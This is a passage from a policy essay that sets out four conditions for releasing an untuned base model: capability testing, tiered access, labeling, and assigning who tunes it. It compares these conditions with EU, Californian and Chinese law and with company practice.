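These laws and policies, together with proposals for reform, support four conditions for releasing an untuned model. Only parts of them are law.

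| Condition | Law | Company policy or voluntary code | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure dangerous capability without safeguards | EU: evaluation for systemic-risk models. California: large developers must follow and report on their own assessment frameworks | OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse. The EU code gives them to outside evaluators | Smaller developers should do this too |
| Match access to risk | EU: mitigation for systemic-risk models, with no fixed form of access | Thresholds and phased access | Tiered release of weights |
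| Label the model clearly | EU and California: some facts about uses and limits, depending on the model | Arcee's warnings on its model card | Warnings should reach a product's users |
| Name who will tune it before public use | No such duty in the EU, California or New York. China: the service provider answers for output | Some developers advise customers to add safeguards | The company offering the product should take this on |

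Measuring capability comes first because the other decisions depend on it. For a base model, this means testing a copy fine-tuned for the dangerous task. Legal duties start at very high levels of compute, but compute is only a rough guide to danger. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and told a state agency to review the definitions every year. A developer of TrueBase's size could reasonably run a limited set of biology and hacking tests without waiting for a law to require them.

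The second condition is mostly a proposal at present. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiers of access to weights based on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. A model well below the danger thresholds could be released to everyone, while a more dangerous one might go only to vetted researchers or stay on the developer's servers. This is more useful than a general rule for or against untuned models, because it would allow the release of a weak base model and restrict a dangerous tuned one. Its weakness is that somebody has to set the tiers, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that developing such a framework will take time.

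Labeling an untuned model takes little effort. A good label would say that the model has had no alignment tuning, whether its pretraining included instruction data, which dangerous capabilities the developer tested, and which uses the model is unsuitable for. Arcee AI discloses the first two and much of the last. The EU's open-source exemption already depends on developers publishing information about a model's capabilities and limitations, so the European Commission could ask for such a label without a new law.

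Neither European nor American law makes anyone responsible for tuning a model like TrueBase, and the last condition addresses this gap. The company that builds a chatbot on the model is better placed to tune it than Arcee, because it knows who its users are and can test the finished product. The base model's licence or documentation could state that anyone who offers the model to the public is responsible for tuning and testing it first. But documentation would not bind anyone, and the developer could lose its EU exemption if a licence term restricted use too broadly. Placing the duty on the company that runs the public service would be simpler and would leave researchers free to use the model untuned.
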